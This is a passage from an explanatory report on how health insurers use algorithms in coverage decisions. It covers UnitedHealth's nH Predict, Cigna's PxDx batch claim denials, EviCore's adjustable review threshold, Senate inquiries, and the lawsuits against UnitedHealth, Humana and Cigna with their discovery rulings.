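All three companies rejected the Senate report. UnitedHealthcare told Fierce Healthcare that the report mischaracterized its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care. CVS said that many of the documents were outdated, or were drafts and internal discussions that did not reflect final decisions. Humana called the report partisan and "laden with errors", and said that Blumenthal's staff had refused to correct mistakes the company pointed out in redacted excerpts. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, accused the staff of cherry-picking anecdotes, according to Axios.

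CVS's objection is partly valid, since the company never used the 2019 models for admissions in the years the report covers. But the objection does not apply to the denial rates, which came from the companies themselves. CVS and Humana also pointed to good results in Medicare audits. CVS's perfect score was for compliance with rules that took effect in 2024, so it is little evidence about decisions made from 2019 to 2022.

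In October 2025, Blumenthal, by then the subcommittee's senior minority member, wrote to UnitedHealthcare to ask whether company policy still barred AI from making final denials (Blumenthal, 2025). In July 2026, after the inspector general had published new denial figures, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wrote to all three companies to ask for records from January 2023 onwards by July 28.

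In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations requested information that would fill several gaps in the 2024 report. It asked how many nursing facility patients received a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage each year, how many appealed, and how many won. It also asked how many of those who won then received another notice, and how soon. The answers could show whether repeated notices, like those Glennette Kell received, were common. The senators also requested all complaints about algorithms and an explanation of why naviHealth denied nursing home residents' requests so much more often than other reviewers did.

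*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, includes the letter to Humana, which also asks about notices and appeals. The CVS letter, from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), gives the company's denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024 as 80 percent in one place and 50.7 percent in another, so readers cannot tell from the letter alone whether the rate rose steeply or slightly after 2022.

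CVS said it would respond, and Humana had no immediate comment, according to *Medicare Advantage insurers face new bipartisan scrutiny over AI and care denials* (Ross and Herman, 2026). UnitedHealth said that it approves the vast majority of post-acute requests and does "not use AI to deny care". The company told Snowbeck that reversals on appeal reflect continuing clinical evaluation, especially when new or more complete information arrives. That is a reasonable explanation for some reversals, and it matches what UnitedHealthcare's staff said about incomplete requests in January 2023. The statement about AI does not settle whether tools influence the people who make the denials, which the senators had also asked about.

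No full replies to the letters seem to be public. Neither senator chairs the subcommittee, and the letters are requests, not subpoenas. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published its own review, which found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how the company applies those policies when it approves or denies care.

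## Records of batch denials at Cigna and adjustable review thresholds at EviCore

Cigna and its subsidiary EviCore also say that physicians make their medical denials. Most of the evidence about them concerns blood tests, scans and heart procedures rather than nursing stays. Reporters from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a business news service, read internal records from both companies and interviewed former staff. They found that Cigna's software selects bills for physicians to reject in bulk, and that EviCore's software determines which requests a person examines.

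### How PxDx turns a mismatch into a denial

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor or laboratory bills Cigna, the claim carries codes for the procedure and the patient's diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it thinks justify each procedure that PxDx checks. A vitamin D test has more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes, according to Cigna's undated web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. The software pays the claim if the diagnosis is on the list and otherwise passes it to a medical director.

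*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) cites former employees who said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system more than a decade earlier, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims. He defended the practice, saying that the list catches care Cigna has a right to refuse and that reviewing each claim would require hiring many more medical directors.

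Rejecting a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a physician reading the file, can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so it used to be cheaper for Cigna to pay. PxDx changed this, as a 2014 presentation about a test for nerve damage shows. Cigna was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would block more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. At $200 or more per review, checking those claims individually would have lost money. Cigna acknowledged "a negative customer experience" and possible extra costs for patients in the presentation, but it added the test.

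### 300,000 denials in two months

Internal spreadsheets show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, about 40 hours' work at that average, and two others denied more than 143,000 between them.

If a doctor signs a batch with a few clicks, the time is spread over every claim in it, so the average does not mean that anyone looked at a particular claim for 1.2 seconds. Either way, 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

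Cigna says that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims PxDx checks, and that PxDx denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims. These figures make the practice sound much smaller, but they can be consistent with the 300,000 denials. If those denials were the remaining 6 percent, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months.

The number of mistaken denials is unknown. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal. At that rate, Cigna would keep 95 percent of the savings even if every appeal succeeded, because the treatment is already over and Cigna has no substitute care to pay for. But Cigna says that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code and receive payment automatically. Those corrections might not count as appeals, so the share of denied claims that Cigna eventually pays could be well above 5 percent. ProPublica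 reported that in May 2023 a House of Representatives committee asked Cigna how many PxDx denials people had appealed and how many the company had reversed. Cigna gave the committee some details of the process, but no such counts seem to be public.

ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland who received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test in 2021. The test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but a patient who has never been tested would have no such record. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

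Ronald Hirsch, a physician who advises hospitals and often criticizes insurers, disputes this example in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. He points out that ProPublica did not give the diagnosis code on the claim, so readers cannot tell whether Cigna followed its published policy. He adds that a positive result does not show the test was justified when the doctor ordered it. Both objections are sound, so the case is weak evidence that the code list was wrong, but they do not affect the evidence about how quickly Cigna's doctors signed denials.

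### Does it matter whether PxDx is AI?

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and its web page calls it "simple sorting technology". The company says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, and only after patients have had them, so it never denies anyone care. It also says that doctors and laboratories in its network should not bill patients for a claim PxDx rejects, and that Medicare has a similar process.

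A nursing-stay denial can send someone home too early, while a PxDx denial mainly affects who pays for care the patient has already received. The patient can still end up paying, as van Terheyden's bill shows, and doctors may order a test less often if they expect trouble getting paid for it.

Cigna is partly right about what to call PxDx. It follows a fixed list and does not learn from data, so most people today would not call it AI, although computer scientists once used the term for many programs built on hand-written rules. It is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a set of steps that a computer follows.

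The answer makes little difference to patients, because a clerk with a paper list could sort the claims in the same way. A mismatch may mean that the patient did not need the test, that someone entered the wrong code, or that the patient has an unusual condition missing from the list. No one can tell which from the codes alone, but a physician who reads the patient's record often can, and can then correct the mistakes of a crude list. Physicians who sign denials in batches without reading the records will pass on any mistakes in the sorting, even if a very accurate model did it.

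Many states require a physician to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would find it difficult to meet the state's requirements if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a judge let some legal claims proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor assess the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

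Van Terheyden's letter said that the test was not "medically necessary", and a medical director signed it. Patients can reasonably take that as a physician's judgement about their case. Hirsch compares the signature on a denial to a chief executive's signature on a paycheck, which nobody takes as proof that the executive checked the sum. That comparison would work if Cigna instead told patients that their doctor had used an unlisted code.

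Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to its own profits. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan, so this may be true of much of the money. Cigna could still gain indirectly, because a plan that costs less is easier to sell. ProPublica noted that the company had not provided evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

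### Four minutes for a case

Cigna's physicians review other cases individually, but some say they had too little time for those as well. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the pressure to work quickly as recounted by Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 15 years. Day handled requests that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. A monthly dashboard that Cigna shared with more than 70 doctors listed four minutes for a prior authorization. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum.

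The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong multiplied the number of cases of each type by the minutes listed for that type, added the results, and divided the total by the time worked. Their calculation matched the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. In October 2020, Cigna told Day to reach at least 70 percent or risk dismissal. A doctor who worked 160 hours a month and handled only prior authorizations would need to decide 1,680 of them a month to reach that score, or more than ten an hour.

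Day said she was slow because she checked the nurses' work. In one file, a nurse had recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient's injury was to the hip and the scan was needed. A doctor who accepted the recommendation without checking it would have wrongly denied the scan. Day and another former medical director said staff called such quick decisions "click and close".

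Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee, said it had never heard the phrase, and said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without saying how. It also argued that rewarding speed could not encourage denials, because approving everything would be faster. Approving would be faster for a doctor who starts with a blank form, but the nurses had already written the denial wording, and a second former medical director agreed with Day that this made denying quicker. Cigna said it does not tie doctors' pay to denials or to the time they spend on a case, but Day's boss had told her in a 2019 email that the volume of cases was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

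### The "dial" at EviCore

EviCore decides prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Cigna has owned it since 2018. In October 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore uses an algorithm "backed by artificial intelligence" that some insiders call "the dial".

A doctor's office enters details of the patient and the procedure, and the algorithm estimates the chance that the request will be approved. The software immediately approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, who compare them with EviCore's medical guidelines. Only a doctor can deny a request. Five former employees said that EviCore could change how many requests went to review. For example, a request that scored 80 percent would be approved automatically if the threshold were 75 percent, but would go to a reviewer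 if it were 95 percent.

Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests, of which 400 score above 95, 400 between 75 and 95, and 200 below 75. Reviewers would approve 85 percent of the middle group and half of the lowest group. With the threshold at 75, they examine 200 requests and deny 100. With the threshold at 95, they examine 600 and deny 160. Denials rise by 60 percent, although the reviewers are no stricter and the guidelines are the same.

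If the reviewers are right, the extra 60 denials are for procedures that patients did not need, which would be a good reason to raise the threshold. But, as with nursing stays, each extra review is another chance for a mistake. Gail Miller, a physician who worked at EviCore in 2018, said that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on cases outside her specialty. A Medicare audit that year found that EviCore's failure to update its cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients.

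The former employees said that EviCore sometimes moved the threshold for commercial reasons. It promised insurers that they would save $3 in medical and other costs for every $1 they paid EviCore. When the savings looked too small to justify a contract, EviCore could send more requests to review without telling the client. It could also send fewer if doctors or employers complained about denials. CVS faced a similar choice between settings for its approval model, but it was choosing as the insurer rather than as an insurer's contractor.

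Under some contracts, called "risk contracts", EviCore takes on the cost of a type of care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost to $8 million, EviCore keeps the $2 million difference or shares it with the insurer. Other contracts pay a flat fee, which gives EviCore less to gain from each denial, though it still has to persuade the client to renew. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that changing the number of reviews did not seem to break any standard. He was more worried that payments based on savings would prevent an objective evaluation.

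### How strong the evidence on EviCore is

Cigna replied for EviCore that it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork. It said that reviewers work separately from the staff who develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts, and apply the guidelines in the same way for every client. EviCore's chief medical officer, Eric Gratias, says the company is in "the approval business" and decides about two-thirds of cases in real time, in Evernorth's *How prior authorization brings value to patients and their health plans* (2024). (Evernorth is the Cigna division that includes EviCore.)

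The former employees could be right even if all of this is true, because a tool that only approves requests can still lead to more denials, as UnitedHealthcare found in its own tests. To rebut their claim, EviCore would need to show that it kept the threshold steady or changed it only for medical reasons.

Still, the former employees' account of the threshold is mostly anonymous, and the article includes no record of a particular change and the denials that followed. An eviCore product page confirms that the company's software routes cases by whether they can meet the clinical requirements, but not that anyone adjusts the software to reach a savings goal.

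The denial rates are also inconclusive. EviCore denied almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, from 2021 onwards. Medicare Advantage plans denied about 7 percent in 2022 and 7.7 percent in 2024, according to AcademyHealth (2026). But EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, which insurers may refuse more often under any system. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, the quarterly denial rate for heart scans varied between 6.1 and almost 15 percent. Changes in either the threshold or the requests could cause this variation.

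Vermont's figures also show that requests for heart scans fell by 38 percent in a little over a year, a drop that denial rates don't capture. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says doctors order fewer inappropriate tests when they know someone is checking. Doctors say the process also discourages them from asking for care that patients need. The number of requests alone cannot show which explanation is right.

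The case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio, shows the harm a wrong denial could do. In late 2021, EviCore twice refused a catheter examination of his heart. His doctor gave up and ordered a stress test, which EviCore approved. Cupp had the test in March 2022, almost three months after the first refusal, and died of cardiac arrest the following night. Three of four heart specialists ProPublica consulted thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the stress test. Nobody has shown that a change in the threshold sent Cupp's request to a reviewer.

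### Comparing the two systems

| | Cigna's PxDx | EviCore's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After treatment, when the bill arrives | Before treatment, when the doctor asks for approval |
| What is automated | Paying matched claims and selecting the rest for denial | Approving high-scoring requests and sending the rest to review |
| Who signs a denial | A medical director, in batches | A physician, after an individual review |
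| What the deployer can adjust | The procedures it checks and the diagnoses it accepts | The score a request needs for automatic approval |

Both systems satisfy a rule that a physician must sign every denial, but they need different checks. At Cigna, the number of denials per doctor and the time spent on them were enough to raise serious doubts about the review. At EviCore, the same figures might look normal even if the company had just raised the threshold to meet a savings target. To detect this, an outsider would need to know each threshold, when it changed and why.

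### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Cigna does not seem to have announced that it has changed PxDx or stopped using it. *How a medical claim is processed* (Southwell, 2026) describes the company's current process without mentioning PxDx. Southwell says Cigna processes and approves most claims automatically, and that a nurse or medical director may check claims for complex treatment. The article does not explain what happens when a claim for a cheap test has the wrong diagnosis code.

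Cigna has made larger changes to prior authorization. Over about a year, it dropped the requirement for 345 tests, procedures and services, according to AHIP (2026). Cigna (2026) says it has reduced medical prior authorizations by about 15 percent in total. Patients no longer need to wait for approval of those services, but Cigna could still check the bills afterwards.

EviCore continues to automate its work. Evernorth's *Transforming medical necessity review* (2025) says that the AI in its intelliPath software only speeds up approvals and a person is involved in any other decision. In material carried by Becker's, EviCore has also promoted an industry commitment to answer up to 80 percent of "approvable" requests almost immediately. That commitment does not limit how many requests EviCore can send to reviewers, and the company does not appear to have published its review thresholds.

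EviCore has also lost some post-acute work. Health Care Service Corporation now owns Cigna's former Medicare business, which it renamed HealthSpring. On January 1, 2026, HealthSpring took over prior authorization for nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation and other post-acute care from EviCore, according to HealthSpring (2025). Later in 2026, Cigna began to consider strategic alternatives for EviCore, citing the industry's progress in standardizing and automating approvals, as Becker's reported in *Cigna weighs ‘strategic alternatives’ for prior auth, utilization management subsidiary*. If Cigna sold EviCore, the new owner could keep both the adjustable threshold and the contracts that reward savings.

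## What the lawsuits have established so far

Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over nH Predict, and Cigna over PxDx. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether either program made or caused a denial. Judges have ruled on narrower questions, such as which claims patients may bring and which internal records UnitedHealth must give the patients' lawyers.

Court documents often prove less than news coverage suggests. A complaint contains only the plaintiffs' version of events. When an insurer asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes this version is true and considers whether the law would then provide a remedy. If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery, and a judge may order one side to hand over documents that could be relevant. The court does not decide at any of these stages whether the plaintiffs' account is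 true.

In September 2026, social media posts presented the UnitedHealth case as breaking news. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that the case was nearly three years old. But Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, also wrote that UnitedHealthcare paid for Gene Lokken's care until "an algorithm determined he was done", a claim Lokken's estate still has to prove.

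### The case against UnitedHealth

Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. They want to represent everyone whose UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan has denied benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. They allege the company used the tool in place of physicians and threatened to fire staff who departed from it. They also say UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because patients won over 90 percent of appeals.

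UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025) and calls the claims "unfounded allegations" (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

UnitedHealth also made two legal arguments that did not depend on what nH Predict does. It argued that the patients had not finished Medicare's appeals process and that federal law overrode their seven claims, all of which relied on state law. Judge John Tunheim ruled on both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on February 13.

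### How a plan can keep its denials out of court

A patient whose claim arises under the Medicare Act must normally get a final decision from the US health department before suing. That means going through every level of appeal, which lawyers call exhausting administrative remedies. The rule gives the department a chance to correct mistakes and build a record. None of the plaintiffs had finished the appeals process.

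The plaintiffs argued that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, not the decisions themselves. Tunheim disagreed and held that the rule applied because their complaint still came from a refusal to pay.

The plaintiffs then said UnitedHealth had made the appeals process impossible to finish. By their account, if a patient won an early appeal, the company issued a new denial and the patient had to start again. If a patient got close to the end, the company paid the claim. Either way, the patient never got a final decision to take to court.

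Such a strategy would cost a plan little. Suppose a plan wrongly stops paying for 1,000 patients' stays, and ten of those patients are still appealing as they approach the last level of appeal. By paying for those ten stays, the plan can prevent a court from examining how it treated all 1,000 patients, while each payment looks like the correction of a single mistake.

A court can sometimes waive the rule. It considers whether the claim is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause harm that later payment could not repair, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the claims were not separate. But he let the case continue because some patients who went without care had allegedly got worse or died, which later payment could not repair, and because the alleged cycle of denials and late payments would make further appeals futile.

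He did not find that UnitedHealth had behaved this way. Dolores Millam's case is some evidence against a fixed policy of paying before a hearing, because it reached a judge, who ordered full payment. The waiver could also be challenged on appeal. Tunheim noted that the federal appeals court for the region has not settled whether a plaintiff must meet all three conditions.

### Why five of the seven claims failed

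Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law where the two conflict, and Congress can extend preemption to a whole subject. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage "shall supersede any State law or regulation" on these plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, this applied only to state laws inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress then removed that condition, so the Act can now block a state law even if a plan could obey both that law and the federal standards.

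The plaintiffs argued that the clause covered only laws and regulations that states had written, not common law, which judges develop case by case. They relied on a 2002 Supreme Court decision about boat safety, which read the phrase "a law or regulation" that way. Tunheim replied that the clause's "any" is broader than "a", and that the boating law, unlike the Medicare Act, has a separate clause protecting common-law claims.

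He then asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrate its purpose.

| Claim | What the court would have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | Continues |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments UnitedHealth owed | Dismissed |
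| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Whether UnitedHealth evaluated claims individually and by reasonable standards | Dismissed |

Federal rules require a plan to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A plan that stopped paying only because the forecast period had ended would seem to break them. But because these rules exist, patients cannot use state law to ask a court whether the plan's method was reasonable. The plaintiffs suggested that state law could supplement the federal rules, but Tunheim answered that those rules were already fairly specific and that a state requirement to use "reasonable standards" would add nothing.

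The ruling therefore leaves the patients' main grievance, that UnitedHealth wrongly refused care, to individual Medicare appeals and to federal regulators.

### A promise about who decides

The two remaining claims rely on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that tells members what their plan covers. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth's version said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive" and did not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim reasoned that a court could judge whether UnitedHealth kept this promise without deciding whether any patient qualified for more care.

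UnitedHealth disagreed, and in March 2025 its lawyer asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification (Pappas, 2025). The company argued that the court would still have to judge whether it had complied with Medicare's rules, which would mean that federal law blocked these claims too. In June, Tunheim refused to reconsider but limited the claims to breaches of the plan document's terms. Another court could accept UnitedHealth's argument. In 2018, a federal court in Montana found that the Medicare Act blocked a contract claim against a UnitedHealth company over a late coverage decision.

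The contract theory lets the case proceed despite the Medicare Act, but the outcome then depends on what it means for physicians to "make decisions". UnitedHealth plainly broke its promise if it denied coverage automatically and nobody looked at the file, and plainly kept it if a physician read the whole file and never saw the forecast. The evidence so far suggests something in between, since coordinators used the forecast to help set review dates and had targets based on it, while a physician made the formal decision.

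UnitedHealth prefers the narrow question of whether nH Predict made denials "in the place of physician medical directors", as UnitedHealth Group put it in February 2026. On that reading, the plaintiffs could lose even if they showed that nH Predict's forecasts influenced thousands of denials. The medical director who cited Frances Walter's 16.6-day forecast may have relied on it too heavily, but was still a physician making a decision. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the court interpreted the promise as a promise of independent clinical judgement.

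The plaintiffs have also pointed to a second promise, which has received less attention. In the plan document, UnitedHealth says it will explain a refusal in writing, and the plaintiffs say these explanations had to list all the reasons accurately. If a physician relied on the algorithm's forecast and the letter mentioned only the patient's progress, UnitedHealth might have broken this promise even though a physician made the decision. UnitedHealth answers that Medicare regulates the content of these letters and that the plaintiffs have not linked their document requests to this promise.

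### The case against Humana

The estate of JoAnne Barrows and four other plaintiffs sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023. They say Humana promised members an individual assessment but instead let nH Predict, a tool it used through naviHealth, decide. According to their complaint, Humana refused to give patients their nH Predict reports, so patients could not find out the real reason for a denial.

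One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges treatment more extreme than anything in Glennette Kell's case against UnitedHealth. Merkley says that Humana refused her the same care seven times in 30 days, even though she kept winning her appeals, and another five times following a further hospital stay a month later. These claims should be easy to check, because each denial and appeal decision leaves a dated record.

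Humana's defence was similar to UnitedHealth's. Humana argued that the patients had not finished their appeals, that they had sued the wrong party and that the Medicare Act blocked their claims. After the Minnesota ruling, Humana stressed in its *Defendant’s Response to Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that Tunheim had dismissed all but two claims in a "nearly-identical case" and had held that every claim was bound up with a claim for benefits.

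The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky took a different view of that last point in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on August 15. The judge noted that the contract claims covered everyone who had bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for care. The members say they paid for decisions by medical professionals and got a cheaper product. They can prove that without showing Humana wrongly denied anything, so most of the claims did not have to go through Medicare's appeals first. The judge waived the requirement for any that did, citing Merkley's repeated denials.

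Humana also argued that its Evidence of Coverage was not a contract. The judge rejected this because the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you". Humana replied that Medicare can already punish plans that mislead members, so federal law covers this subject as well. The judge answered that, on the plaintiffs' account, Medicare would never review Humana's conduct because no member completes the appeals. This is not a strong answer, because Medicare can audit a plan or take enforcement action without waiting for an appeal.

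The judge granted part of Humana's request for dismissal and denied the rest. The plaintiffs had already conceded in April that the Medicare Act blocked three of their eight claims. Humana was still defending the case in September 2026, according to Potter.

### The case against Cigna

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, concerns PxDx, which plaintiffs say let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. Cigna calls PxDx simple sorting technology. Potter listed the case as still active in September 2026.

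The 2025 ruling that let some claims continue, which Courthouse News reported, resembles the one in Minnesota, since it too pointed to the company's own words about who assesses the need for care. But the Medicare Act does not stand in the way of a dispute over private coverage outside Medicare. (A different federal law, ERISA, governs most employers' health plans and has its own limits on state-law claims.)

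The speed of the PxDx denials may also help the plaintiffs suing Cigna show that no doctor made a real decision, whereas the Minnesota plaintiffs need evidence of what influenced individual reviews.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed splitting discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' nursing facility cases, after which UnitedHealth would ask the court to end the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who supervises discovery, rejected the plan because the facts about these plaintiffs were too closely tied to the facts about the other people they hoped to represent.

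By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced over 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. The plaintiffs requested more, which the company called a fishing expedition. Elkins ruled on seven categories of requests on March 9, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Category | What UnitedHealth must provide | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies on post-acute care | Policies and training for nursing facility claims, and documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, and on compliance with general medical standards |
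| B. Development and use of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| C. Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and any projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
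| D. Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or other AI used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | The same records for all other naviHealth staff |
| F. AI Review Board | The internal board's reviews of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
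| G. Staff behind coverage cut-offs | Names and contact details of those who helped decide on notices for 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for all patients, which would involve thousands of employees |

Many of these records must go back to 2017, although UnitedHealth says it did not use nH Predict until July 2019. Elkins reasoned that the plaintiffs should be able to see whether training, incentives and denials changed when the company adopted the tool. The tool would look less important if UnitedHealth had used similar length-of-stay targets before 2019, and the plaintiffs' account would look stronger if the targets first appeared with it.

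The savings projections could show what UnitedHealth expected to gain from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth argued that pursuing profit is normal business and cannot prove bad faith. It is right that a wish to save money doesn't establish a breach of contract, but a projection that depended on ending stays near the forecast date would be evidence of how managers intended to use the tool. The review board's records could show whether anyone inside the company had raised concerns about using it that way.

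Because the source code and data were refused, the lawsuit may never test whether nH Predict is accurate. The contract theory does not require that test, because UnitedHealth could break a promise that physicians will decide even if the tool's forecasts are excellent. The case is also unlikely to explain UnitedHealthcare's high denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation, because naviHealth swore that it does not use nH Predict for that care and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

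The 300 patients could provide the broadest evidence so far if the two sides choose them at random and the plaintiffs also obtain the patients' medical records and forecasts. If half of the notices in such a sample ended coverage within a day of the forecast date, the share among all patients would probably be between 44 and 56 percent. The plaintiffs would still have to use the records to show how many of those patients needed more care.

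Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days, until March 30. Georgetown University's page on the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc*, later listed April 29 as the date for the company's response, so the court may have allowed another month. The page also lists a joint request in February to keep material sealed. Discovery documents go to opposing lawyers, and the public sees only what the parties or the court put in open filings.

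### What the patients could recover

In March 2026, the plaintiffs asked for every bid UnitedHealth had submitted to Medicare since 2017. Each year, a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid that projects its cost per member, and Medicare approves or rejects the figures. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers explained in April that the company might have overstated how much care members would use. For example, if a bid assumed nursing stays of 18 days and the insurer planned to stop paying after 14, the approved price would be too high.

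UnitedHealth calls this theory baseless, and no bid in the public filings supports it. CVS's hurried search for savings before a bid suggests that an insurer may do the opposite.

In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed rate doctrine. Under this doctrine, a court cannot award damages based on the difference between a price a regulator approved and the price it might otherwise have approved, even if the plaintiff alleges fraud. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it could not have responded sooner to a theory it first heard in April. Elkins allowed the defence after a hearing on September 1 and gave the company seven days to file an amended answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's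 *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether the defence is correct.

This dispute shows why damages are a problem for the contract theory. The most obvious measure of harm is what patients paid for care after coverage ended, which in Lokken's case was roughly $150,000 over a year. But to award that sum, a court might have to decide whether Medicare's rules entitled him to the care, and Tunheim let the contract claims proceed because they did not require a court to decide that. The plaintiffs could instead ask for their premiums back, but UnitedHealth says that many members pay no premium. Damages based on the price Medicare approved would conflict with the filed rate doctrine.

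The plaintiffs could therefore prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise and still recover little money. They have also asked for an injunction, a court order to change the company's conduct. Winning one could matter more to future patients than damages.

### The next decisions

By August 10, 2026, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath. Elkins moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence from September 14 to October 14 and told both sides to propose other new dates. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, sets a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent the wider group and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Some of these dates may have changed since.

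During the delay, estates have replaced the plaintiffs Frank Perry, Carol Clemens and, after a request in *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), William Hull. Of the eight remaining plaintiffs, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner are patients suing on their own behalf.

The request to represent the wider group could matter as much as a trial. In a class action, the plaintiffs must show that the court can answer an important question for everyone at once. Whether UnitedHealth had a company-wide practice of ending coverage at the forecast date could be such a question. But if physicians judged each patient separately, the court might have to examine thousands of decisions one by one. The proposed group also includes only people who lost benefits *because of* nH Predict, so the court may need to know why UnitedHealth denied each claim before it can identify the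 group's members.

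## What denial and appeal statistics show about wrongful denials

The patients' lawyers argue that UnitedHealth must know its denials are often wrong, because patients who appeal nearly always win. Federal figures show that insurers reverse many of the denials that patients appeal, including almost all of those for nursing facilities. But most patients never appeal, so the figures don't show how many denials were wrong. The best figures come from the inspector general of the US health department, whose office investigates Medicare and other programmes.

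### The inspector general's studies

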